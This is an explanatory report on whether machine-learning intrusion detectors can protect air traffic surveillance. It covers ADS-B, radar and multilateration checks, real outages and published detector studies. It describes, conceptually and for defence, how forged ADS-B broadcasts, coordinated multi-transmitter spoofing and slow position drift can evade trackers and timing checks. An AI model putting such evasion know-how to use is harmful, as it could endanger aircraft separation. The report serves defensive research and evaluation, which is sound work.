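# Machine-learning intrusion detection for air traffic surveillance: whether it can protect safety-critical infrastructure, and what operators require before trusting it

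## Air traffic surveillance, its weaknesses and what an intrusion detector watches

Air traffic surveillance is the set of sensors, networks and software that tells air traffic controllers where aircraft are. Controllers use it to keep aircraft apart, typically by 1,000 feet vertically or five nautical miles horizontally (three nearer to airports). In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. It handles more than 44,000 flights a day and employs over 14,000 controllers, according to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

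Much of the surveillance equipment dates from a time when few people could build a transmitter that imitated an aircraft, or reach the networks that link radars to control centres. Both have become easier. An intrusion detector monitors data or network traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Researchers now propose detectors for surveillance data that use machine learning to decide when to raise an alarm. Whether such a detector can help depends first on what the data normally look like and how many harmless things disturb them.

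### From the aircraft to the screen

A primary radar measures an aircraft's distance by sending out a radio pulse and timing the echo. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the echo from an airliner 100 kilometres away returns after about 667 microseconds. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing. This works without any equipment on the aircraft or cooperation from its crew. But the echo doesn't identify the aircraft, most air traffic radars can't measure its height, and rain, birds and wind turbines also return echoes.

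A secondary radar interrogates the aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies automatically with an identity code and the altitude from the aircraft's instruments. The radar calculates range and bearing from the reply, after subtracting the transponder's known delay. The ground station therefore measures position itself, but the identity and altitude it receives are accurate only if the contents of the reply are.

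An aircraft using Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) works out its own position, usually by satellite navigation, and broadcasts it about twice a second to anyone with a receiver. ADS-B ground stations cost far less than rotating radars, and the positions are often more precise. However, the broadcasts are not authenticated, so a receiver cannot verify from the message alone which transmitter sent it or whether the position is true.

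Multilateration uses the same transmissions but locates the transmitter by comparing when a signal arrives at several receivers. If the signal reaches one receiver ten microseconds before another, the transmitter is about three kilometres nearer to the first. Each such difference places the transmitter somewhere on a curved surface, and its position is where the surfaces from different pairs of receivers cross. The method needs very well synchronised clocks, but it does not rely on the position given in the message, so it can also be used to check ADS-B.

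Sensor sites send their reports across the ground network in ASTERIX, a binary message format maintained by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. Each data block starts with a category number that determines how to read the rest. Category 48 carries reports from a single radar, category 21 carries ADS-B reports, and category 62 carries finished tracks. ASTERIX has no built-in way to verify who sent a message or whether it was altered on the way. The surrounding network has to provide that protection through separate circuits, firewalls and encryption between sites.

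A program called the tracker then merges the reports. For each aircraft it keeps an estimate of position and speed, predicts where the aircraft will be when the next report is due, and looks for a report close to the prediction. In its simplest form the correction is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (report − prediction)

K is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the sensor is more precise relative to the prediction. If the tracker predicts that the airliner is 50.0 kilometres from a reference point, a report puts it at 50.4, and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 50.1. A report far from every prediction updates no track, but several such reports that are consistent with one another start a new one. When reports stop, the tracker keeps predicting the aircraft's position for a short time and then drops the track.

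Engineers designed this arithmetic for noisy sensors, and it handles random error well. It gives much less protection against false reports that agree with one another, because the tracker recognises an aircraft by a run of consistent reports.

The controller's display draws each track as a symbol with a label showing callsign, altitude and speed. The callsign comes from a separate flight data system, which matches flight plans to tracks. A display can therefore show every aircraft in the right place and still lack information that controllers need.

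Controllers know the traffic and can ask a pilot to confirm a position, but they do not normally see ASTERIX messages or router logs. Engineers maintain the sensors, the network and the tracker, and can take a faulty radar out of the feed. Security analysts look for intruders, often from an operations centre that also covers the organisation's office computers. An alarm about a forged aircraft does not clearly belong to any one of these groups, because it concerns the controller's traffic and the engineer's sensor, and the analyst who understands the attack may know little about either.

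### What an attack could do to the picture

Attackers could work by radio or through the network. For the controller, the effect on the picture matters more than the route.

A false aircraft is a track that corresponds to no real aircraft. In the early 2010s, security researchers used inexpensive programmable radios to show that ordinary ADS-B receivers process forged messages the same way as real ones. False ASTERIX messages on the ground network could have the same effect. A controller who treats the track as real has to steer real traffic around it. The evidence comes from laboratories and simulations, and there is no well-documented public case of an attacker putting a false aircraft on a working controller's display.

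An altered position is arguably worse, because the controller sees the expected aircraft and callsign in the wrong place and measures separation from there. Researchers have deliberately altered messages in experiments. In service, the same effect comes through global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. If an aircraft's receiver locks on to false satellite signals sent by an attacker (spoofing), the aircraft can broadcast a wrong position over ADS-B even though its transmitter is genuine and working correctly.

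Jamming is a cruder attack, in which a strong signal drowns out the one the receiver needs, on either the surveillance or the satellite navigation frequencies. Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation are the best-documented threats in everyday operations. Crews have encountered both around several conflict zones since at least 2023, and GAO's audit includes a map of identified hotspots. Radar measures aircraft positions without relying on satellite navigation, so a provider with radar coverage still has an independent source of position data. A provider that has replaced radar with ADS-B has less to fall back on.

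Aircraft can also disappear from the surveillance picture. An attacker could cause this by jamming or by blocking messages on the network, but an aircraft may simply not be transmitting. After an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington in January 2025, senators objected to the Army frequently turning off its ADS-B broadcasts, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. A detector that treated every aircraft that wasn't broadcasting as suspect would have raised alarms about official flights.

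An intruder in the ground network could produce any of these effects from the inside and could reach many sensors at once. The available evidence covers weaknesses in these networks more than the consequences of intrusions. Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight* reports that incidents in US aviation have involved poor patching, default passwords, weak separation between networks, and operational technology (the computers that monitor or control physical processes) open to the internet. According to the article, successful exploitation could interfere with aircraft location information, which is a reason for concern but not evidence that intruders have done so.

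### What the FAA can and cannot monitor

In its audit of 21 September 2026, GAO selected eight systems that depend on the radio spectrum and compared them with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. GAO found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats, but had not completed the risk and mitigation assessments, or the updated security documents, needed to deal with them. The FAA also had no defined, real-time monitoring and detection capability for all spectrum-related threats.

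The wording means the FAA may still monitor some threats, or monitor in ways that it has not formally defined. The FAA lacks a capability that covers all the threats as they happen. A single detector for forged ADS-B messages would close only part of that gap. It would not protect the text messages between pilots and controllers, where GAO found weak authentication and gave the example of a fraudulent message cancelling a clearance.

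GAO made nine recommendations to the FAA on managing spectrum risks, working better with other organisations and securing those text applications. The Department of Transportation agreed to all nine. Cooperation matters because a pilot or an airline may be the first to notice interference, but GAO found that the FAA had no policies or procedures for sharing information with non-federal partners outside its established working groups. The FAA fully met two of eight leading practices for collaboration and partly met the other six.

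Monitoring computer networks is a separate matter. In another 2026 report, GAO rated the FAA's objective of improving cyber monitoring, detection and response as "partially implemented".

### When faults and friendly signals look like attacks

On 1 March 2025, flight crews approaching Reagan Washington National Airport received cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft that did not exist. The warnings came from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of surrounding aircraft and works independently of controllers. Shepardson reports in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* that at least a dozen flights were affected and some broke off their landings. The FAA and Senator Ted Cruz attributed the alerts to counter-drone tests by the Secret Service and the Navy. Cruz told the Senate Commerce Committee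 that the Navy had apparently used the same band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned both agencies beforehand.

The Secret Service denied involvement, according to the headline of Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. But a letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats cites an FAA determination that the Secret Service had operated its counter-drone system outside the agreed requirements. The FAA's attribution is the best available account, though one of the agencies it names disputes its part. If it is right, friendly equipment produced the false-aircraft effect in real operations, without an attacker.

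The cause of the British outage of 8 September 2026 is clearer. Controllers at London Area Control, who mainly handle flights above 24,500 feet over England and Wales, lost access to some live flight data. NATS (2026), the country's main air navigation service provider, traced the failure to a previously unknown defect in old software, which corrupted flight data when several very specific events coincided. A built-in safeguard then cut the link between the flight data system and the control centre. An intruder might also leave corrupted records and a severed connection. In a preliminary report eight days after the outage, NATS reported no evidence of malicious or cyber activity "at this stage".

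Controllers could see aircraft on radar and speak to them throughout, but they lost automatic handovers to neighbouring centres. They had to do the handovers by hand, so they had to accept less traffic. NATS had expected around 8,000 flights that day and handled 6,094. NATS divided the response between a "Bronze" team, mostly engineers, who worked on the fault, and a "Silver" team, mostly operational staff, who kept the traffic safe.

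The American outage of 13 November 2026 looked even more like an attack. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, instability spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports. The government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA described about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network settled after the network contractor blocked both sites.

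In a textbook denial-of-service attack, a flood of connection attempts overwhelms a network. When telecom problems triggered a nationwide ground stop, the White House Situation Room became involved, but by the next day the conclusion was that "it's not a cyber issue" (Ma, 2026, *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*). The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack, and its *Nationwide Ground Stop* page attributed the disruption to "a technical problem".

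The parties still disagree about what went wrong and whose mistake it was, but none of their accounts involves an attacker. On 30 November the contractor, L3Harris (2026), blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit had made worse. According to Hanson, the maker of the routers where the flood began had said earlier that month that the device worked as the installer had configured it. Chappell (2026), in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said a contractor trying to solve a network problem had inadvertently triggered the ground stop. The FAA's written account, dated 15 November, described the root cause as still under investigation.

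A network detector would probably have been right to raise an alarm that afternoon, but labelling the problem correctly would have been hard. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy complained that L3Harris had been too slow to find and contain the problem. An early alarm that pointed to Amarillo and El Dorado could have saved hours, but one that reported a hostile intrusion might have sent people looking for an attacker when they needed to disconnect a router.

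Engineers distinguish safety, which is protection against harm from faults, mistakes and bad luck, from security, which is protection against people who mean to cause harm or gain access they should not have. The British software defect needed several unlikely events to coincide, and a safety engineer can reason about how often that will happen. But an attacker can arrange the coincidence, repeat it, and change method if the first attempt fails. Safety and security also affect each other. For example, cutting off a suspect radar for security may create a safety problem by removing a good sensor when controllers need it, even if the suspicion was reasonable.

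### What a detector watches and how it decides

A detector at a radio receiver can examine the strength, frequency and arrival time of signals. A detector on the ground network can check which machines exchange ASTERIX messages, how often, and whether the messages have a valid form. A detector that works on decoded data can examine the reported positions, speeds and altitudes, or the tracks built from them. A detector that watches only network behaviour will miss a forged broadcast that reaches a genuine ground station, because the station will put it into a valid ASTERIX message and send it along the usual route.

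The oldest kind of intrusion detector compares data with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. When a pattern matches, the analyst knows quite precisely what the detector has found. A new attack, or a known one altered enough, produces no match.

Hand-written rules describe what should never happen. An airliner should not jump 50 kilometres between two reports a second apart, and one router should not make 200 connection attempts a second. A limit on connection attempts could have caught the November flood without a signature for it, and an engineer could have seen what triggered the alarm. Someone has to choose the limits, though, and a tight limit flags unusual but harmless traffic, while a patient attacker may stay below a loose one.

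A learned detector uses a decision rule that developers fit to data by machine learning. They may train it on examples marked "attack" and "harmless", or on normal traffic alone, in which case it gives a high score to whatever differs from that traffic. It can pick up combinations of small oddities that nobody would think to write a rule for. It is also limited by its training data, and if it was trained on normal traffic alone, a high score means only that something is unusual, which could be a failing router rather than an attack.

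Researchers judge all these detectors by counting right and wrong decisions. The table below shows an invented test with 10,000 cases, 200 of which are attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one, here 98 of 9,800, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks, here 180 of 278, or about 65%. About one alarm in three is therefore false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%. With the same detector, precision falls as attacks become rarer.

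The F1-score combines precision and detection rate in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

The F1 score for this test is about 0.75. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector cannot score well by raising an alarm on every case when most cases are harmless. But F1 gives a missed attack and a false alarm the same weight, which few controllers would accept without asking about the consequences of each. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less useful, because this detector reaches 98.8% and a device that never raised an alarm would reach 98%.

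The meaning of a test score also depends on what counts as one case, which may be a message, a minute of traffic or a whole flight. If the 200 attack cases above were forged messages from a single false aircraft, the detector would have caught 90% of the messages and 100% of the attacks. Readers could not tell from the score whether the first alarm came in time for a controller to use it.

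## Checks on surveillance data that need no machine learning

Engineers could check an aircraft's reported position long before anyone proposed using a learned detector. They can measure where the transmission came from, or compare the report with radar and with the aircraft's recent track. A learned detector is worth certifying only if it detects problems that these checks miss, or detects the same problems sooner.

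### Timing the signal

In multilateration, a one-microsecond difference in arrival time corresponds to a difference of about 300 metres in distance. Suppose an aircraft reports a position 60 kilometres from receiver A and 90 kilometres from receiver B. Its signal should reach A 100 microseconds before it reaches B. A measured difference of only 20 microseconds would put the transmitter about 6 kilometres nearer to A than to B, instead of 30, so either the report is false or one of the receivers' clocks is wrong.

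Locating an aircraft in three dimensions takes four receivers, but two are enough to test a reported position, because most false positions would not match the difference between the signal's arrival times at the two receivers. Landzaat, Driessen and Van Hintum (2024) tried this in *TDOA based ADS-B validation using a Particle Filter and Statistical Hypothesis testing*, using data from the North Sea system of LVNL, the Dutch air navigation service provider. LVNL must validate ADS-B positions before using them to keep aircraft apart, according to Landzaat's master's thesis, *Multilateration based ADS-B validation using a Particle Filter* (2023). The validation program keeps 50,000 candidate positions for each aircraft, gives more weight to those that fit the arrival times, and compares the weighted candidates with the reported position.

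The program accepted every genuine message from two flights. It rejected up to 5% of those from a low-flying helicopter, because the arrival times gave a poor estimate of height. Landzaat and colleagues then shifted the reports from one of the flights sideways. The most sensitive of their three decision rules accepted 87% of messages shifted by 1,000 metres, but only 3% of those shifted by 1,500 metres. That is good enough for a horizontal separation of five nautical miles (about 9.3 kilometres). The results for height are more worrying, because controllers may separate aircraft by only 1,000 feet (about 300 metres), and the same rule accepted 58% of messages shifted vertically by 500 metres. The results for shifted messages come from a single flight and uncalibrated measurements, so a tuned system might do better.

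Synchronising the station clocks is the expensive part of multilateration, because a timing error of a tenth of a microsecond corresponds to 30 metres. *Wide-area Multilateration Airspace Surveillance with Unsynchronized Low-Cost ADS-B Receivers* (2025) calls synchronisation between stations "complicated and costly" and notes that many commercial systems get their time from GNSS. Jamming or spoofing GNSS could therefore disturb both the aircraft's position and the system meant to check it. The paper instead calculates the clock errors along with the aircraft positions. Five stations hearing four aircraft give 16 time differences for 16 unknowns, which is the minimum, and more aircraft help. So far, the evidence for this method comes from simulations.

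In *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*, Baege, Schaller and colleagues found another way to handle clocks that differ. If two clocks differ by a fixed amount, every time difference in a flight is wrong by that same amount, so they measured how much the error varied along the track. It hardly varies for a flight that reports its true positions, but it varies a lot for a transmitter that stays in one place while reporting a journey across Central Europe.

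They ran the method on eight months of data from the OpenSky Network, a research network of volunteer-run receivers. It found faulty aircraft equipment, receivers with the wrong location on record and two aircraft using the same address, but no clear evidence of widespread malicious spoofing. In simulated attacks, the method flagged 81% of tracks forged from one fixed position, and 97% of those with more than 1,000 messages. It also flagged 0.08% of unmodified tracks, some of which had real defects. When the simulation used false satellite signals to lead aircraft 20 degrees off course, the detection rate fell to 48%. A diverted aircraft produces much the same timing errors as a receiver with the wrong recorded location, so lowering the threshold would also flag more faulty receivers.

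A well-equipped attacker can get past timing checks such as multilateration. *Investigation of Multi-device Location Spoofing Attacks on Air Traffic Control* (Moser, Leu and colleagues, 2016) showed experimentally that several coordinated transmitters could produce timing errors indistinguishable from those of legitimate aircraft. *Universal Spoofing of Real-World Aircraft Multilateration* (Senn, Tresoldi and Moser, 2025) examined the same weakness in real-world systems. Forgery is still much harder against multilateration than against a single ADS-B receiver.

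### Radar and the tracker's own test

Radar is the obvious check on ADS-B positions because it doesn't rely on satellite navigation. An older FAA planning paper named secondary radar as the near-term backup for ADS-B, and a provider that keeps its radars for that purpose already has most of what it needs to compare the two. *Secure ADS-B usage in ATC tracking* (Pourvoyeur and Heidger, 2014) proposed security checks for the tracker at DFS, the German provider, because ADS-B positions, unlike radar positions, come from the aircraft itself.

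The comparison has to account for timing differences and radar error. A secondary radar updates every 5 to 12 seconds, according to Ngamboé Mvogo's doctoral thesis, *Securing the ADS-B Protocol* (2025). An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 1.25 to 3 kilometres in that time, so the computer has to estimate both positions for the same moment before comparing them. A radar bearing error of 0.1 degrees misplaces an aircraft 200 kilometres away by about 350 metres.

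The tracker can also run a test without a second sensor, since it predicts each aircraft's next position anyway. Call the gap between prediction and report v. A gap of 300 metres may be ordinary for a poor sensor and alarming for a good one, so the test scales it by S, the expected spread of the gap, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the report:

d² = v′ S⁻¹ v

In two dimensions, v has two components and S is a two-by-two matrix. If the errors are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-square distribution, and a genuine report exceeds a limit x with probability e^(−x/2). Setting that probability to 0.001 gives x = −2 ln(0.001), or about 13.8. The tracker flags any report whose d² exceeds this limit.

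Take an aircraft whose predicted position has a standard deviation of 80 metres along the track and 40 metres across it. The report's own errors are 60 and 30 metres. Independent errors add as squares, so the expected spread of the gap is √(80² + 60²) = 100 metres along the track and √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres across it. A report 300 metres ahead of the prediction and 50 metres to one side gives

d² = (300 ÷ 100)² + (50 ÷ 50)² = 9 + 1 = 10

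and passes. If the report is 150 metres to one side instead, d² is 9 + 9 = 18 and the tracker flags it.

At two reports a second, a check with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag each genuine aircraft about every eight minutes, so engineers would normally wait for several flags close together before alerting anyone.

The main weakness of this test is that it can miss slow changes. After each report that passes, the tracker moves its estimate part of the way towards the reported position and bases its next prediction on the new estimate. If the false position drifts 10 metres further from the true one with every report, and the tracker corrects a quarter of the gap between its prediction and each report, the gap settles at 40 metres, because a quarter of 40 is the 10 metres that each new report adds. Even if the whole gap lies across the track, d² is only 0.64. After five minutes, the false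 position is 6 kilometres from the true one, which is more than the three-mile separation that controllers use near airports. A tracker that also estimates speed would follow the false reports even more closely.

Ngamboé Mvogo's thesis calls this "frog boiling", the established name. A tighter limit would help only a little and would flag more legitimate aircraft. Comparing the reports with a track built only from radar works much better, because false ADS-B reports can't shift that track.

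### One receiver, or several hundred

ADS-B is attractive partly because one station can cover a radius of up to 400 kilometres. In *Intrusion Detection for Airborne Communication using PHY-Layer Information*, Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic (2015) quote figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) that put the cost of en-route surveillance at $380,000 with ADS-B and $6 million to $14 million with radar. A check that needs four stations reduces that saving, so they looked for one that works with a single receiver.

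Three checks use signal strength. A real aircraft's signal weakens as it flies away from the receiver, so strength should fall as the reported distance grows. Strength should also change smoothly over time, which can be measured by autocorrelation, a comparison of a series with a delayed copy of itself. Airliners also transmit alternately from an antenna on top and one underneath, and the two signals usually differ slightly in strength at the receiver.

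The test data were 7,159 real flights that one rooftop receiver recorded in 24 hours, plus 143 simulated attackers of each of three types. The first type transmitted at constant power, the second at random power, and the third adjusted its power to suit the position it was reporting.

| Check | Genuine flights flagged | Adjusted power detected | Random power detected | Constant power detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
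| Strength against distance | 18.6% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Autocorrelation | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Two antennas | 3.9% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% |
| All features, learned classifier | under 0.01% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |

Strohmeier and colleagues' best-known result, detecting attackers within 40 seconds (the time it takes to collect 200 messages at 5.4 a second), came from the classifier in the last row, which learned what genuine flights look like and rejected everything else. The statistical tests alone were easy to fool or flagged too many genuine flights. For instance, attackers who adjusted their transmission power matched signal strength to distance more closely than real aircraft do, which fooled the simple tests but which the classifier flagged as abnormal.

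The study therefore offers modest support for using some machine learning. The attackers were simulated, and the genuine flights all came from one receiver on one day. Signal strength would also be a poor way to detect false satellite navigation, because the signal still comes from a real aircraft with two antennas.

In *Trust the Crowd*, Jansen, Niu and colleagues (2021) used 729 OpenSky receivers across Europe. Their system starts with hand-written rules, all of which a careful forger could satisfy. An aircraft may not report a speed above 1,200 kilometres an hour or move more than 500 metres in a second, and each new position must lie within 100 metres of where the reported speed and heading would put it.

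The main check therefore compares the receivers that picked up each message with those that usually pick up messages from the aircraft's reported position. A fixed rule would not work because a receiver normally misses 10% to 75% of messages, depending on distance, obstacles and traffic. Jansen and colleagues divided Europe into squares of about 10 kilometres and trained decision trees (a simple kind of learned classifier) on nearly 133 million real messages from one day and a similar number of simulated false ones. The system averages the results over 5 to 15 minutes before deciding, because judging single messages produced too many mistakes.

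Injecting a false aircraft lowered its score almost at once. False satellite navigation signals took longer to detect. When they led an aircraft 5 degrees off its path, the system caught about 96% of cases within an hour, with a median delay of 15 to 17 minutes. At 1 degree, it caught 65% to 77%, typically after about 40 minutes. At 45 degrees, it caught over 99%, but the median delay was still roughly six to nine minutes. Detection at this speed could help an engineer decide whether to trust a sensor, but it is far too slow for a controller with two aircraft converging.

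The reported false-alarm rate was 0% because the researchers set the alarm limit at the lowest score that any of their 1,000 genuine test tracks produced, which meant none of those tracks could raise an alarm. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that there will be no false alarms.

The system also needs at least three honest receivers in range, and 63% of Europe's area had that coverage on the day of the test. It works only while attackers don't know where the receivers are. Volunteers may be able to keep their receivers' locations private, but a national provider would probably find that harder.

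### Why ADS-B has no authentication

An ADS-B message is too short to hold a typical digital signature, the usual tool for rejecting forged messages outright. The sender computes a signature from the message with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A common type takes 512 bits. An ADS-B message is 112 bits long, and only 56 of those carry the message type and its contents, so one signature would fill ten messages. These would add traffic to a frequency that is already crowded in busy airspace, because radar replies, multilateration and collision avoidance use it too.

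Shorter codes require the sender and every receiver to share a secret key. As Ngamboé Mvogo points out, any of those receivers could then forge messages. Public keys avoid that problem, but aviation has no system for issuing and vouching for them for aircraft worldwide.

The equipment already in service also makes it hard to add authentication to ADS-B. By EUROCONTROL's count, aircraft with transmitters that meet version 2 of the ADS-B standard made 96.3% of flights in February 2024. Existing receivers have to be able to read any new kind of message, and changes to avionics can take years because of certification and international standards. In 2026, Mofolo's *Towards a Resilience Framework for Securing ADS-B Surveillance Systems* still described the broadcasts as unauthenticated and gave much the same reasons.

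The obstacles are probably temporary. Ngamboé Mvogo's design attaches a short code to each message and releases the key only when it is too late for a forger to use it. The extra bits travel in the phase of the radio signal, which older receivers ignore. In tests, commercial receivers could still read the messages, and the design added very little traffic to the channel. The design still needs an international system for certifying aircraft keys, which may take longer than the engineering.

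Even then, detection would still be needed. Ngamboé Mvogo argues that keys can be stolen, leaked or misused, so receivers also need a way to notice false data that arrive with a valid code. False satellite navigation signals seem to me an even stronger reason for detection.

 An aircraft that has locked on to false signals would sign its wrong position with a perfectly good key.

### What gets past these checks

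Many places have only one ADS-B receiver in range, or none, especially at low altitude, in remote regions and over the sea. Darabseh, AlKhzaimi and Pöpper (2020) proposed a way to assess messages that reach only one receiver. Over oceans, satellites can replace ground stations. Aireon's *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026) proposes comparing reported positions with positions calculated from signal timing at satellites, although Aireon is describing its own commercial system. A learned detector could help at a lone station by combining weak clues, as the signal-strength study did.

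A false track that obeys the laws of physics and changes gradually will pass both the hand-written rules and the chi-square test. A model trained on past traffic might still detect it if aircraft of that type don't normally fly that route at that height. Landzaat and colleagues are sceptical of such models because a replayed recording of a real flight contains nothing abnormal. They add that good training examples of forged messages are hard to obtain.

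Tampering inside the ground network can happen after the receivers have done their checks. A comparison with radar may still catch an intruder who alters ADS-B reports on their way to the control centre, but not one who alters both feeds consistently. A machine-learning detector might flag a change in the timing or volume of the ASTERIX traffic. Authentication between sites would stop many of these alterations to the data without machine learning, and a provider can install it on its own network without waiting for worldwide agreement. It would not stop an intruder who controls a machine that holds the keys.

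## How learned detectors work on aircraft reports and radar traffic

Real airliners on a given route climb at similar rates, cruise within a narrow range of altitudes and usually begin descending at about the same distance from the airport. Physics does not require these patterns, but a neural network can learn them from recorded flights. How it learns them depends on whether developers train it on normal traffic alone or on labelled examples that include attacks.

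### Training on normal traffic alone

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses a sequence of aircraft reports into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the sequence from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so training on normal flights favours the patterns that many flights share. The decoder should therefore rebuild unusual sequences less accurately.

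The score measures how badly the network rebuilt the run. For a window of N reports with M values in each, it is usually the mean squared error:

score = Σ (x − x̂)² ÷ (N × M)

Here x is a reported value, x̂ is the network's version of it, and the sum covers every value in the window. Developers rescale the values first, because otherwise an altitude error of 100 feet would outweigh a speed error of 10 knots. They then score many normal windows, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores, and often set the alarm limit at μ + 3σ.

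A hypothetical detector looks only at speed, in windows of four reports. Its scores on normal traffic have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is 2.5. The speeds below are in knots.

| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal flight | 450 | 450 | 451 | 451 | |
| Network's version | 449 | 451 | 451 | 450 | 0.75 |
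| Same flight, false speeds | 452 | 454 | 457 | 459 | |
| Network's version | 452 | 453 | 454 | 455 | 6.5 |

The false speeds raise an alarm. If the network had rebuilt them as 452, 454, 456 and 458, however, the score would have been 0.5, lower than for the genuine flight. This could happen because real aircraft also accelerate, and a network that has learned to rebuild real acceleration well may rebuild false acceleration just as well.

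Most of these detectors use a recurrent network, which reads the reports in order and carries information forward from one to the next. The common type is long short-term memory (LSTM). It updates a set of stored numbers at every report:

new store = f × old store + i × new information

The network calculates f and i, both between 0 and 1, from the latest report and its own previous output. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the store hardly changes, so a climb that began 30 reports ago can still affect the output.

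Some detectors predict the next report instead of rebuilding a whole window, then score the report by how far it is from the prediction. The tracker's chi-square test works the same way, but the tracker predicts from a formula for motion and the network from past flights. Both can miss a drift that is slow enough.

Pirolley, Couturier and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Toolbox for Anomaly Detection in Low-Flying Aircraft Surveillance*, used prediction to counter an attacker who surrounds a real aircraft with false copies. Their LSTM network takes 64 reports and predicts the next latitude and longitude, with a typical error of about 14 metres. In simulated attacks, 98.5% of the false copies had a larger prediction error than the real aircraft. This is a good result for identifying the real aircraft among its copies, but deciding whether a lone track is false is harder because there is no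 real aircraft to compare it with.

Training a detector on normal traffic requires no examples of attacks, which hardly exist outside laboratories. But the recordings must be free of attacks, since a network trained on tampered data would learn the tampering as normal. The anomaly score also doesn't show what caused an anomaly. *Detecting Controllers' Actions in Past Mode S Data by Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection* used an autoencoder to look for controllers' interventions in recorded flights, as a step towards realistic training simulations. Olive and Basora (2019), in *Identifying Anomalies in past en-route Trajectories with Clustering and Anomaly Detection Methods*, did something similar with seven months of traffic in one sector of the Bordeaux control centre. Autoencoders are good at finding the kind of anomaly a controller creates by turning an aircraft away from its usual route,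 so a security detector built this way could raise alarms about the controllers' own work.

### One decoder, then one for each phase of flight

Habler and Shabtai applied the recurrent autoencoder to ADS-B in 2018. They trained an LSTM version on legitimate flights from take-off to landing and treated a large reconstruction error as a sign of false messages. Pirolley and colleagues give its false-positive rate as less than 4.5%. The detector processed each aircraft separately, without information about surrounding traffic. Akerman, Habler and Shabtai addressed this limitation a year later by converting the messages from a whole area into a sequence of images.

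Another difficulty is that flight data look quite different in climb, cruise and descent. A single decoder has to learn to reconstruct the steady loss of height that is normal near the destination, even though the same pattern would be alarming halfway there. In *DAE*, Chevrot, Vernotte and Legeard (2021) therefore used one encoder with three decoders, one for each phase. They later renamed the design a contextual autoencoder.

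Their detector takes one report every two seconds and groups the reports into one-minute windows of 30. From each report it uses altitude, vertical rate, ground speed, the distance from the previous report, and the angle between the aircraft's track and the direct line to its destination. The encoder reduces the 150 values in each window to 10 numbers. A separate program works out the phase of flight and sends the 10 numbers to the decoder for that phase, which has its own alarm limit.

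Chevrot and colleagues trained it on 1,008 European flights from late 2020. They compared it with three other designs, including Habler and Shabtai's, using altered flights from January 2021 and some unaltered ones. The table below also includes an isolation forest, a much simpler method that measures how easily random splits of the data separate one case from the rest.

| Test | One decoder | Three decoders | Isolation forest |
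|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradual change of speed: windows detected | 80.9% | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| Invented crash: windows detected | 0.3% | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| Constant shift in position: windows detected | 3.3% | 5.3% | 49.1% |
| Forced diversion to Minsk: windows detected | 63.7% | 30.1% | 100% |
| Normal flights around the world: windows flagged | 0.6% | 1.1% | 31.3% |

The extra decoders improved detection most for the invented crashes. The single decoder reconstructed these as ordinary descents and missed nearly all of them. But the three-decoder design also relied on a hand-written rule. The phase-finding program could misclassify a crash as a normal descent, so the researchers made it output "cruise" whenever the aircraft was more than 300 kilometres from its departure or arrival airport. The cruise decoder was trained on level flight, so it reconstructed the crash badly. The improvement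 therefore came partly from a rule that an engineer could use without a neural network.

The most worrying result involves a constant shift in position. When Chevrot and colleagues moved flights by one degree of latitude and one of longitude, or about 132 kilometres, their detector missed almost all of the affected windows. It missed them because, to make it work anywhere in the world, they had replaced latitude and longitude with the distance between successive reports. A constant shift changes that distance only once, when it begins, so later reports look normal. A radar or a pair of time-synchronised receivers would easily expose an error this large.

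The diversion to Minsk took place on 23 May 2021, when Belarus forced down Ryanair flight 4978 on its way from Athens to Vilnius. The three-decoder detector raised its alarm as the aircraft turned, two minutes before the crew signalled an emergency. The researchers had marked the flight as abnormal only from the emergency signal onwards, so the test counted those early alarms as false. The score returned to normal after the turn, which explains the low detection rate. Staff at the control centre would have wanted to know about the diversion, but a security analyst looking for forged messages would have found none, because the aircraft reported its true position throughout.

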